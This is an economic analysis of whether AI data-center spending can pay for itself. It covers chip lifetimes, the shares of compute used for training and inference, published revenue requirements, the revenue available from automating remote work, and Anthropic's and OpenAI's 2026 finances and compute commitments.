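The chips themselves can last longer than three years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, points out that Google's cloud service switched off its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and that Microsoft's cloud service retired the V100 after eight. At a research computing center with 448 A100s and 608 H100s, staff replaced six cards in total, over 895 days for the A100s and 146 days for the H100s. That is less than 1% a year for either model. A higher figure of 9% a year comes from a misreading of Meta's report on training Llama 3. The report counted interruptions to the training run, most of which didn't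 require replacing a chip.

It's much less clear how long chips keep earning enough. Zeoli argues that they earn most in their early years. In a simple calculation, if new chips offer 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, a one-year-old chip must rent for about 29% less than when it was new to stay competitive. Its rent falls to 36% of the original after three years and 19% after five, so it earns nearly three-quarters of its six-year revenue in the first three years. Spreading the chip's cost evenly over six years charges only half of it to those first three, so profits look too high at first and too low later, even if six years is the right lifetime.

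So far, rents have held up better than this. Lee and Greenbaum find that prices for the A100 and H100 are still high enough to suggest useful lives of five to six years or more. A CoreWeave executive made a similar claim about the V100 and A100 in sponsored content published by The Information, though CoreWeave rents out such chips and borrows to buy them. But this evidence comes from a period of severe shortage, when customers take whatever chips they can get, and Lee and Greenbaum accept that the shortage could explain the prices.

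*How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) argues that an old chip that still works doesn't prove that the accounts are right or that the investment earned enough. Foxconn's chairman puts the power bill for a gigawatt at $1.3 billion a year. A site that needs $25 billion of revenue to break even could lose 90% of it and still pay for its electricity, so the owner would keep the chips running long after they had stopped earning a return.

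The three-year view looks wrong for the market up to late 2026, but it could become right later. If supply catches up with demand, old chips will have to compete with new ones on price and will lose value faster. This would raise break-even revenue just as rents were falling. Owners who are short of power rather than chips might also retire working hardware early, since newer chips would earn more from the same electricity.

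### Training and research

Only computers that serve customers bring in revenue. Suppose that half of the gigawatt goes to training new models and running experiments. The site must still earn $25 billion a year to break even, but only $25 billion worth of its hardware now serves customers. Each dollar of that hardware must bring in a dollar a year instead of 50 cents.

In general, if a share *s* of the computers serves customers and each dollar of that equipment earns *q* a year, then

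*ρ* = *s* × *q*

More training lowers *s*, which lowers *ρ*. A company that rents its training computers will usually record the rent as a cost, which lowers *m* instead. The effect on what the company can afford is similar, but an analyst has to avoid counting the same computers in both *s* and *m*.

Estimates of *s* vary. If inference has used 60–80% of chips, as Epoch AI estimates, each dollar of customer-serving equipment must earn 63 to 83 cents. S&P Global (2026) finds that the industry spent more on AI infrastructure for training and fine-tuning in 2025 ($127 billion) than for inference ($101 billion). Excluding another $109 billion for data preparation, inference accounted for 44% of this spending, which raises the requirement to $1.13. The firm expects spending on inference to overtake spending on training in 2027 and to reach $532 billion in 2030, compared with $336 billion for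 training. Inference's share would then be 61%, and the requirement would be 82 cents. In its *2026 Global Data Center Outlook*, JLL also expects inference to overtake training around 2027.

If these forecasts are right, the revenue requirement will get easier to meet over time, though continued scaling of training runs would make it harder. If the largest run's share of AI capacity keeps doubling each year, it will reach about 20% in 2028, and the remaining computers will have to earn a quarter more per dollar while that run lasts.

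A developer that stopped training could use all its chips to serve customers, and *ρ* would jump, but its models would soon fall behind those of its rivals. In Lee and Greenbaum's analysis, a long period dominated by training has little effect on how much infrastructure the industry builds, but it delays the date at which that infrastructure starts to pay for itself. With *g* far above *r*, the delay also means more years of dependence on investors.

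### What the whole industry would have to earn

Published estimates of how much money AI needs by about 2030 range from $650 billion to nearly $8 trillion. Some count construction spending over several years and others count revenue in one year, so many can't be compared directly.

McKinsey's *The cost of compute* estimates how much companies will invest in data centers for AI by 2030. In its main scenario, they invest $5.2 trillion and add 125 gigawatts of capacity, at about $42 billion per gigawatt. If demand is weak, they add 78 gigawatts for $3.7 trillion, and if it is strong, 205 gigawatts for $7.9 trillion. McKinsey doesn't say how much revenue would justify these investments.

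*$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI's scaling trend* (2025), by the consultancy Bain, starts from capital spending of $500 billion a year, which Bain estimates would meet worldwide demand for 200 gigawatts of computing by 2030. Bain concluded from cloud companies' accounts that they can sustain capital spending of about a quarter of revenue, so spending $500 billion a year requires $2 trillion of annual revenue. It then assumed that businesses moved all of their in-house computing budgets to the cloud, and added the savings they could expect from using AI in sales, marketing, customer support and research. The total was still $800 billion short.

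A year later, Bain's estimate of the revenue required had tripled. *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031* (Dina, 2026) reports that Bain now expects spending to reach $1.5 trillion a year by 2031, which at the same ratio of one to four requires $6 trillion of revenue. That is about 5% of what the world economy produces today. The new estimate is for one year later than the old one and includes upgrades to existing equipment. Bain also seems to have assumed much cheaper data centers in its old estimate. Judging by the 2026 report, the world had about 80 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, so reaching 200 would have taken about 120 more. Five years of spending at $500 billion a year would have allowed only $21 billion per gigawatt, roughly half of McKinsey's price. Bain now expects companies to spend $5–6.5 trillion on nearly 150 gigawatts by 2030, or $33–43 billion per gigawatt. It also estimates that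 five companies alone could spend $780 billion on capex in 2026.

Bain expects existing kinds of AI products to bring in $1.2–1.8 trillion a year by 2031. Businesses would pay $1–1.4 trillion of this, and the rest would come from consumers, partly through advertising. To fill the gap of about $4.2 trillion, Bain suggests chatbots that replace web search ($100–200 billion or more), self-driving vehicles and industrial automation ($400 billion), and robots and simulations ($900 billion). These add up to about $1.5 trillion, so some $2.7 trillion would have to come from products that don't exist yet. Quinn (2026) therefore argues in *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI's $6 Trillion Buildout* that raising productivity won't be enough to justify the investment.

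This conclusion depends heavily on the ratio of one to four. In the worked example, a company can pay for its own equipment as long as capex takes no more than 60% of revenue. Spending of $1.5 trillion then requires $2.5 trillion of revenue, not $6 trillion. An industry that earned $6 trillion on those terms would have $2.1 trillion left over every year after buying all its hardware. But if AI companies kept only 25 cents of each dollar of revenue as surplus, they would need $6 trillion to finance themselves, which is Bain's figure. Whether the estimate is $2.5 trillion or $6 trillion therefore depends mostly on the value assumed for *m*.

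At the other extreme, J.P. Morgan Asset Management says that a 10% return on current AI investments could require $650 billion a year in revenue, equivalent to $35 a month from every iPhone user. JPMorgan's analysts compare this with more than $5 trillion of investment over five years, which implies annual revenue of 13 cents per dollar invested. Investors would receive 10 of those cents, leaving three to pay for electricity, staff and new chips. Three cents can't be enough when the equipment lasts five years. At the example's 50 cents per dollar, $650 billion would support about $1.3 trillion of computers, so it is more plausible as the revenue needed for what companies had already built by about 2025.

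To compare the estimates on the same basis, suppose the value of the computers grows 20% a year and everything else is as in the worked example. Yearly spending is then 40% of *K*. Break-even revenue is 1.25 times spending, and the revenue needed to self-finance is 1.67 times.

| Estimate | Yearly spending | Published revenue requirement | Revenue to break even | Revenue to self-finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
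| Bain, 2025, for 2030 | $0.5 trillion | $2 trillion | $0.6 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| McKinsey, average over five years | $1.0 trillion | none | $1.3 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| Bain, 2026, for 2031 (Dina) | $1.5 trillion | $6 trillion | $1.9 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| Lee and Greenbaum, for 2031 | $1.6 trillion | none | $2.0 trillion | $2.7 trillion |

Lee and Greenbaum base their spending projections on Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's sales, so the projections reflect what analysts expect companies to buy but don't show whether customers will pay for it. In their baseline, spending rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, about 16% a year. SemiAnalysis expects similar growth for AI chips after 2027, at 14% a year. If the fleet's value eventually grew at 16% too, self-financing would require only a fifth more revenue than breaking even.

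By Bain's estimates, existing kinds of products could bring the industry close to breaking even in 2031 if their revenue reaches the top of the range and companies keep 60% of it. All of that revenue would have to come from final customers. When a business pays OpenAI and OpenAI pays Microsoft for computing, OpenAI and Microsoft both record revenue, but only the business's payment brings new money into the industry.

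## From automated work to cash for building

Suppose a company pays an accountant $100 to write a monthly report. AI then takes over the drafting, and the company pays the accountant $20 to check the result. The company would save money if the AI cost less than $80, but because several sellers compete, it pays $8. If the seller's costs resemble Anthropic's in the third quarter of 2026, about $4.70 of the $8 goes on compute and $2.10 on staff and other expenses. That leaves $1.20 for expansion.

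AI could therefore take over a lot of work without earning enough to pay for much larger computers. Leaving aside new uses, the revenue from automated work is

revenue = wages paid for the work × share automated × price as a share of the wage

### The wages paid for remote work

Erdil estimated that people who do remote work earn about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and $20 trillion worldwide. Labor receives about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, according to the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman. With output of just under $27 trillion, this gives

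$26.8 trillion × 0.60 × 0.46 ≈ $7.4 trillion

With today's output of about $30 trillion, the result would be $8.3 trillion.

The United States is about a quarter of the world economy, so multiplying the US figure by four gives roughly $30 trillion for the world. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer jobs that people can do remotely. The size of that reduction is a judgment. The lower figure implies that remote work accounts for about 16% of output outside the United States, compared with 28% inside it.

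Erdil then treated $20 trillion as the yearly revenue at which AI would have automated all remote work, and asked when Nvidia's revenue would reach it. But wages are a poor forecast of revenue. If competition drives the price of AI work down to a tenth of the wage, AI could do all remote work for $2 trillion a year. If revenue doubles every year, it would reach $2 trillion more than three years before $20 trillion, so Erdil's method would date full automation too late.

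New uses, by contrast, increase AI revenue. A small firm that has never paid a lawyer to read its routine contracts might pay for AI to read all of them. The seller earns this revenue without replacing anyone's wages, so AI revenue could pass $20 trillion while people still do plenty of remote work.

How far prices fall depends partly on how much it costs to do the work with AI. Erdil points out that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at tasks like searching the web and writing reports, which OpenAI's Deep Research does. AI has the smallest advantage in the kinds of work that evolution has shaped the human brain to do efficiently. He expects that the last tasks AI learns to do will be expensive at first. Their price would then stay closer to the human wage, though much of the money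 would be spent on inference.

The table shows how much revenue AI would earn from the $20 trillion at different prices, without any new uses.

| Share of remote work automated | Price is 5% of the wage | Price is 20% of the wage | Price is 50% of the wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.1 trillion | $0.4 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 25% | $0.25 trillion | $1 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| 50% | $0.5 trillion | $2 trillion | $5 trillion |
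| 100% | $1 trillion | $4 trillion | $10 trillion |

Under the assumptions of the one-gigawatt example, AI companies would need about $2 trillion of revenue to break even on the spending that Lee and Greenbaum project for 2031. They could earn that by automating half of all remote work and charging a fifth of the human wage for it. If they charged a twentieth, automating all remote work would bring in only half of what they need.

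OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year at that pace. This is about 0.5% of the world's remote-work wages. Some of this revenue comes from new uses and personal subscriptions, so the two companies have captured an even smaller share of those wages.

### Competition and the price of AI

A customer won't pay more for AI than the work is worth, and a seller can't keep charging less than the cost of inference. Between those limits, the price depends mostly on how many sellers offer something similar.

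Open-weight models make it harder for other AI developers to charge high prices. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the model, so any company with suitable chips can run it. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many of the strongest ones. A company that hosts such a model doesn't have to recover the cost of training it, so it can profit by charging slightly more than inference costs. A developer that keeps its model private can charge a large premium only while its model is clearly better or switching is troublesome for customers.

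Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and stays ahead of free, open models for six months. To recover its development cost in those six months, it has to earn $10 billion a year after paying for inference. If the next model costs $12.5 billion and has the same six-month lead, it has to earn $25 billion a year. Competition from open models therefore becomes more dangerous to developers as training runs grow.

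Cheap open models threaten chip owners less than AI developers. A customer who switches from Claude to a Chinese open-weight model still needs chips to run it, and often rents them from an American cloud company. But Anthropic loses the premium that would have paid for research and the next training run. Cheap open models could therefore leave the world with plenty of data centers for inference and nobody willing to fund a much larger training run.

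Sellers are already cutting prices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the increase would have been about $6 billion without the reductions. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI cut its prices aggressively and its revenue grew by almost 50% in the same quarter. OpenAI also released new models and sold more AI agents that quarter, so the price cuts may explain only part of the growth.

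Higher usage can make up for lower prices, but it takes more usage to maintain the surplus than to maintain revenue. Suppose it costs 30 cents to serve a request that sells for a dollar. If the price falls to 50 cents, usage has to double to keep revenue the same. But the surplus on each request falls from 70 cents to 20, so usage has to rise to 3.5 times its original level to keep the total surplus the same.

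For now, a shortage of compute helps sellers. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A rival that charges less can't take many customers if it can't get the chips to serve them. If supply catches up, prices will probably fall faster than they did in 2026.

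### Customers' budgets

Usage charges made up about 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. An agent that works for hours can run up a large bill, and a finance department can respond by capping what each team may spend. Once a customer reaches its cap, a price cut lets it buy more AI but doesn't increase the seller's revenue.

Caps have not held down total spending so far. At the end of September, customers who were already paying Anthropic a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, a net revenue retention of about 900% (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). About 250 customers had each brought in at least $10 million over the previous twelve months.

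Customers would struggle to sustain such increases for long. If a software firm spends $2,000 a year on AI per engineer, a ninefold increase would bring this to $18,000 and a second to $162,000, about as much as many engineers earn. Long before then, the firm would need to employ fewer engineers or sell much more software. AI revenue therefore depends on the progress of automation, because a firm can spend a few percent of its wage bill on a helpful tool but can spend half only if AI replaces much of the work.

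### Revenue per chip

Revenue per chip shows whether AI earns more from the same hardware as it becomes more capable. In April 2025, Erdil estimated that the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent, which was close to world output per person. He divided revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars by a worldwide stock in the low millions of H100-equivalents.

Erdil argued that this figure had hardly changed since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, despite large improvements in the models. He attributed revenue growth entirely to companies buying more chips. He saw no reason for the figure to rise much until AI automated the whole economy, and said he wouldn't be surprised if it fell by 2030.

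No industry-wide estimate for 2026 uses the same method, but growth in revenue and computing capacity gives a partial update. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion over the year to the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's almost tripled to $10 billion, so it was about $3.5 billion a year earlier. Their combined revenue therefore grew about 5.5-fold. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The two companies' revenue thus roughly doubled relative to that capacity.

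If the rest of the industry did as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, revenue per H100-equivalent would now be about $20,000. That is a big assumption, because those two companies may have taken business from others or used a larger share of the chips.

Nearly all the improvement seems to come from Anthropic. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. If both trends held over the past year, Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute tripled, while OpenAI's barely changed. Erdil's claim still fits OpenAI, at least per dollar of compute, but it no longer fits Anthropic, which has the highest revenue.

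Newer chips may account for much of the rise in revenue per unit of compute. Li estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could do about 1.8 times as much of this work. The companies' revenue grew only about 1.2 times as fast as the world's capacity to run agents. They earned more per unit of compute mainly because each unit did more work, not because customers paid much more for the same work.

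The computers in the one-gigawatt example break even when they earn 50 cents of revenue a year per dollar of their value. An H100 cost $45,000 in 2024, so annual revenue of $10,000 was only 22 cents per dollar. At Abilene's price of about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, annual revenue of $20,000 would be 65 cents per dollar.

Even if revenue per chip stayed at $10,000 a year, AI computers would break even once an H100-equivalent cost $20,000. If price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, the price would fall from Abilene's level to $20,000 in a little over a year. The build-out could therefore be profitable on Erdil's flat trend, though revenue would then grow no faster than the stock of chips.

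### What Anthropic has left after costs

A company must publish detailed accounts before it sells shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator, on November 2. The filing is the best available evidence on whether a frontier developer can earn more than it spends.

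Rijo, who quotes the amendment at length, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.956 billion and its operating loss at $567 million. In the second quarter, the company made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.555 billion. Anthropic attributes the change from profit to loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts, and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations.

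Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating profit of $2,463 million, or 15% of revenue. According to Nolan, this measure excludes stock-based pay and the donation charges. The adjusted and unadjusted results differ by about $3.0 billion, and subtracting the donation charges leaves about $1.0 billion for stock-based pay.

Leaving these items out is reasonable when estimating what Anthropic can spend on compute, because neither takes cash out of the company in that quarter. But stock-based pay should be counted when judging whether the business is profitable, because shareholders give up part of the company to pay the staff, and employees would want more of their pay in cash if the share price fell far enough.

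You's estimate of Anthropic's third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure is nearly $10 billion. Subtracting this and the excluded items from total operating expenses of $17.5 billion leaves about $4.5 billion for everything else.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | about $10.0 billion | 59% |
| Cash pay, sales and other costs | about $4.5 billion | 26% |
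| Adjusted operating profit | $2.5 billion | 15% |
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | 100% |

Anthropic rents most of its compute, so its 15% margin comes after paying for hardware, unlike the 60% surplus in the one-gigawatt example. To compare them, one has to add the rent back and take away the cost of electricity. A year's power for a gigawatt costs about $1.3 billion and the full yearly cost of the site is about $8.5 billion, so electricity might be 15% of the $10 billion. With stock-based pay counted as a cost, the surplus is then

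$17.0 billion − $5.5 billion − $1.5 billion = $10.0 billion

or 59% of revenue. The example's 60% was an illustrative number, but it turns out to be about right for the most successful AI developer.

Such a surplus can't pay for rapid growth. If the computers earn 50–65 cents a year per dollar of their value, the fleet can grow by only 10–20% a year under the self-financing condition. By comparison, Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023.

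Anthropic also pays for the research needed to keep scaling. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) reports that the company spent $2.4 billion, or 15% of revenue, on serving customers in the first half of 2026, and $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research. These figures need caution because together they imply $1.35 of revenue per dollar of compute, while Anthropic claims more than two dollars in the same article. Both ratios can be right only if they are based on different definitions of compute.

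If research takes most of the compute, Anthropic could make a large profit by cutting research, but scaling would slow. A developer that breaks even after paying for its research already funds its current level of training from revenue.

Anthropic has come close to this very quickly. It lost more than $8 billion from operations in 2025, on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, but told investors it had positive cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*).

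Within 2026, however, Anthropic's adjusted margin fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third, so it kept only about five cents of each extra dollar of revenue. Expensive short-term compute explains much of the decline. If that compute cost 50% more than it would have under a long contract, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion extra, and without that premium its margin would have been about 24%. The company plans to replace short-term compute as longer contracts and its own dedicated data centers come into use.

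About $21.9 billion of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Investors can exchange these debts for shares, so the liability grows on paper when the company becomes more valuable. This makes the net loss far larger than the operating loss and a poor guide to the business's performance. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has used very little of its investors' money, having raised $141 billion and kept $131 billion on hand.

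### What Anthropic has promised to spend

As of its November 10 amendment, Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Some contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic must pay even for capacity it doesn't use.

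There are two simple ways to work out how much revenue these commitments require. One is to assume that Anthropic keeps earning $1.70 for each dollar it spends on compute, as it did in the third quarter. The other is to find the revenue that would just cover the commitments plus Anthropic's other cash costs, which ran at about $18 billion a year that quarter.

| Period | Commitments | Average per year | Revenue per year to cover costs | Revenue per year at $1.70 per dollar |
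|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 – September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion | $89 billion | $120 billion |
| October 2027 – December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion | $135 billion | $199 billion |
| 2031 – 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion | $48 billion | $51 billion |

The lower estimates are too low if Anthropic hires more staff, which it surely will, but Anthropic could also accept a thinner margin than in the third quarter. A reasonable range for 2028–2030 is therefore $135–200 billion a year.

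Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026. To reach the range by mid-2029, it would have to grow roughly 20–45% a year. That is slow compared with its recent growth, so meeting the commitments requires continued success, but not growth as fast as in 2026.

The totals could still change. About $213.8 billion of an earlier total of $895.4 billion was in arrangements that Anthropic could still terminate or that depended on conditions. If all of that were due before 2031 and none of it was spent, the average bill from October 2026 through 2030 would drop from $106 billion a year to about $56 billion. Contracts without a fixed price could add $150–175 billion over time.

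Anthropic's customers have committed to much less spending than Anthropic itself has. Kahn reports that many of them can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, contracted revenue that Anthropic had yet to earn was about $10.8 billion, or 15% of the compute bill for the twelve months from October. The company has been offering discounts to businesses that commit to minimum spending over several years, which makes its revenue safer but lowers its prices.

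Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company has to order compute years before it knows how much revenue that compute will bring. If it orders too little, it will lose customers, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. Amodei said that Anthropic therefore plans around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If the company still plans this way, it thinks revenue will probably be well above what its commitments require, though outsiders can't check how good its forecasts are.

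The commitments are large, but they wouldn't keep compute spending growing at its recent rate. Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If that quadrupled each year, it would reach $160 billion a year by autumn 2027 and $640 billion by autumn 2028, more in a single year than Anthropic has committed for the whole period to the end of 2030. After 2030, its existing contracts average only $30 billion a year. The commitments are evidence that Anthropic expects to afford perhaps three times its present spending, but they don't show whether it can keep multiplying that spending in the 2030s.

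### OpenAI's larger losses

OpenAI spends more than Anthropic and earns less. Its finances are harder to judge because the figures come from journalists' sources and documents they have seen rather than from a public filing. In October 2026 the Financial Times cut its estimate of OpenAI's run-rate from about $68 billion to $50 billion to correct a miscalculation (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*).

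| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
| Stock-based pay, left out above | about $1.0 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Donation matching, left out above | $2.0 billion | not reported |
| Operating result | $0.6 billion loss | about $13.5 billion loss |
| Latest run-rate revenue | $81 billion (October) | $50 billion (September) |
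| Compute commitments | $900.9 billion | about $750 billion |

The figure for OpenAI's stock-based pay comes from *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界 that cites the Wall Street Journal. The commitments are the ones Parekh (2026) gave in September in *AI: Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race*. OpenAI's commitments equal fifteen years of its revenue at its September pace, and Anthropic's equal eleven years of its revenue at its October pace.

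The revenue figures aren't fully comparable. Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. This makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI than it would if both used the same rule. It also lowers Anthropic's margin, because the partners' share counts as both revenue and a cost. However, a different accounting rule couldn't turn OpenAI's loss into a profit.

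OpenAI's adjusted loss fell from 150% of revenue in the second quarter to 109% in the third, but it grew in dollars. Costs before stock-based pay rose by $4.1 billion, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion, while revenue rose by $3.3 billion, so OpenAI spent an extra $1.24 for every extra dollar of revenue.

If revenue and costs both kept growing at their third-quarter rates, revenue would catch up with costs in about a year. But OpenAI's revenue had grown by only 18% in the second quarter, more slowly than costs grew in the third. At those rates, the company would never break even without cutting spending, most obviously on compute for research.

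Together, the two companies received $27.0 billion from customers in the third quarter, about three-quarters of the $35.4 billion they spent, excluding stock-based pay and donation matching. Investors have to pay for much of OpenAI's compute even at the present scale, and both companies have contracted for far more compute.

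## Whether revenue growth slows as revenue rises

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed contracts they can pay for only if their revenue keeps growing quickly. So far it has grown several-fold a year. Growth this fast usually slows as a company or industry gets bigger, and forecasts for the 2030s depend heavily on how quickly it slows.

### Erdil's extrapolation

Erdil based his 2025 forecast on Nvidia's revenue. He thought this was probably the best measure of the industry, because Nvidia publishes accounts every quarter and sells chips to large technology companies as well as AI developers. He asked when Nvidia's revenue would reach $20 trillion a year, his estimate of what the world pays for remote work.

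Nvidia was then about seven doublings short of $20 trillion, since $20 trillion divided by 2⁷ is $156 billion. If every doubling took a year, Nvidia would get there in seven years, close to the seven to eight years that Erdil got by extending the trend.

But Erdil expected growth to slow. To see how much this matters, measure growth in doublings per year, and suppose the rate falls by the same fraction *f* each time revenue doubles. Each doubling then takes *x* = 1/(1 − *f*) times as long as the one before. If the first takes *d* years, *n* doublings take

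*T* = *d* × (1 + *x* + *x*² + … + *x*^(*n*−1)) = *d* × (*x*^*n* − 1) / (*x* − 1)

In Erdil's preferred forecast, growth rates fall by around 30% per doubling, so *x* is about 1.43. With seven doublings and a first doubling of one year,

*T* = (1.43⁷ − 1) / (1.43 − 1) ≈ 26 years

If growth rates halve with each doubling, *x* is 2 and the wait is 2⁷ − 1 = 127 years.

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Length of the seventh doubling | Total for seven doublings |
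|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 7 years |
| 10% | 1.9 years | 10 years |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 15 years |
| 30% | 8.5 years | 26 years |
| 33% | 11 years | 32 years |
| 40% | 21 years | 52 years |
| 50% | 64 years | 127 years |

All seven rows start from the same revenue and growth rate, so the assumed slowdown accounts for the whole difference between 7 and 127 years.

Erdil chose the 30% rather than measuring it, as a compromise between extrapolating Nvidia's revenue at constant percentage growth and extrapolating it linearly. He considered linear growth because Nvidia's annualized revenue had risen by about $20 billion every quarter since early 2023. When growth is linear, the growth rate halves each time revenue doubles. If Nvidia added $80 billion a year, it would need about 250 years to reach $20 trillion, which Erdil considered far too pessimistic.

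In the table, a 10% fall in growth rates per doubling adds only three years to the wait for full automation, and the wait reaches 20 years only when growth rates fall by about 25% per doubling. The table therefore doesn't support his argument that the exact percentage matters little because any slowdown would put full automation decades away.

The $20 trillion threshold also matters much more if growth slows. If AI work sells for a tenth of the wage, the threshold drops to $2 trillion. With constant growth, revenue reaches the lower threshold only a little over three years sooner. With a 30% slowdown, it gets there in about six and a half years instead of 26, because the lower threshold removes the last doublings, which are the slowest. Anyone who expects both falling prices and slowing growth therefore has reason to doubt Erdil's date.

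### The internet and software companies

Erdil's main example of a sudden slowdown is the internet. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average during the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion, but is still below $10 trillion. Erdil counts at most two more doublings since 2000, after inflation. That limit may be slightly too low, since growth to $10 trillion would be almost three doublings even after accounting for prices nearly doubling, but growth clearly slowed sharply in either case.

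Internet revenue grew for a decade without slowing, and then its growth rate fell by about 90%. His model instead assumes that growth slows with each doubling. If the growth rate had fallen by 30% per doubling from the start, the ten doublings of the 1990s would have taken 80 years.

The example is better evidence that growth stops suddenly than that it fades gradually. If AI revenue growth stops suddenly, the size revenue reaches first matters a lot. World output was about $34 trillion in 2000, so internet companies' revenue was about 2.4% of it when the boom ended. The same share of today's world economy is $2.8 trillion, sixteen times what customers were paying for generative AI in June 2026. On this comparison, AI revenue could double four more times before it stalled.

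The two totals don't measure quite the same thing. An online shop counts the full price of every book it sells as revenue, including the part it pays the publisher, so internet revenue looks large relative to what the technology itself earned.

Software companies' revenue growth seems to slow even faster than Erdil assumed. In data from the investment firm ICONIQ on fast-growing software companies with more than $50 million in revenue, growth rates drop by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. If AI revenue followed the same pattern, it would take 32 to 127 years to double seven times.

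But a company with $50 million in revenue often sells one product to one kind of customer, and its growth slows as it runs out of new customers of that kind. AI developers' products become useful to new customers as they improve. These developers are also already far larger than the companies in that sample.

Very large companies are a closer match in size. Only seven US companies in the past fifty years went from $10 billion to $100 billion in sales within ten years, according to an Epoch AI finding reported by The Decoder. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, taking seven years each, or about 39% growth a year. Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose ninefold in ten months. Comparing run-rate revenue with full-year sales makes Anthropic's growth look faster, but not by enough to explain a gap this big.

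Anthropic was also catching up with OpenAI, so its revenue growth overstates the market's. To avoid this problem, You and Bye add the two companies' revenues together.

| Period | Combined run-rate revenue | Growth at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3.1 times |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.7 times |
| January–August 2026 | $30 billion to $105 billion | 7.5 times |

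Revenue doubled more than five times over this period, and growth sped up. If applied at the start of 2025, beginning with the 2024 growth rate, the 30% rule would have predicted about $28 billion for August 2026. Constant growth would have given $42 billion, but the two companies reached $105 billion. The rule therefore failed to predict AI developers' revenue even twenty months ahead, though this doesn't refute Erdil, who applied it to Nvidia and meant it for the long run.

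Nvidia's revenue has probably risen above the straight line too. On that line, it would be about $350 billion a year in mid-2027. SemiAnalysis expects worldwide spending on AI chips to be $627 billion that year, so Nvidia would return to the line only if its share of that spending fell to about 55%. But the slowdown SemiAnalysis expects after 2027 would be more abrupt than Erdil's.

### Anthropic's growth before and after July 2026

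Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage charges by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees. Ehsan (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* that one strong month can therefore raise the figure quickly.

The $81 billion for October 31, 2026 comes from Anthropic's filing, and Ehsan calculated about $71 billion for September 30. The figures for December to May come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and You and Bye give the reported figure for July.

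| Date | Run-rate revenue | Approximate growth per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | |
| April 2026 | $30 billion | over 40% |
| Late May | $47 billion | 30% |
| End of July | $65 billion | 17% |
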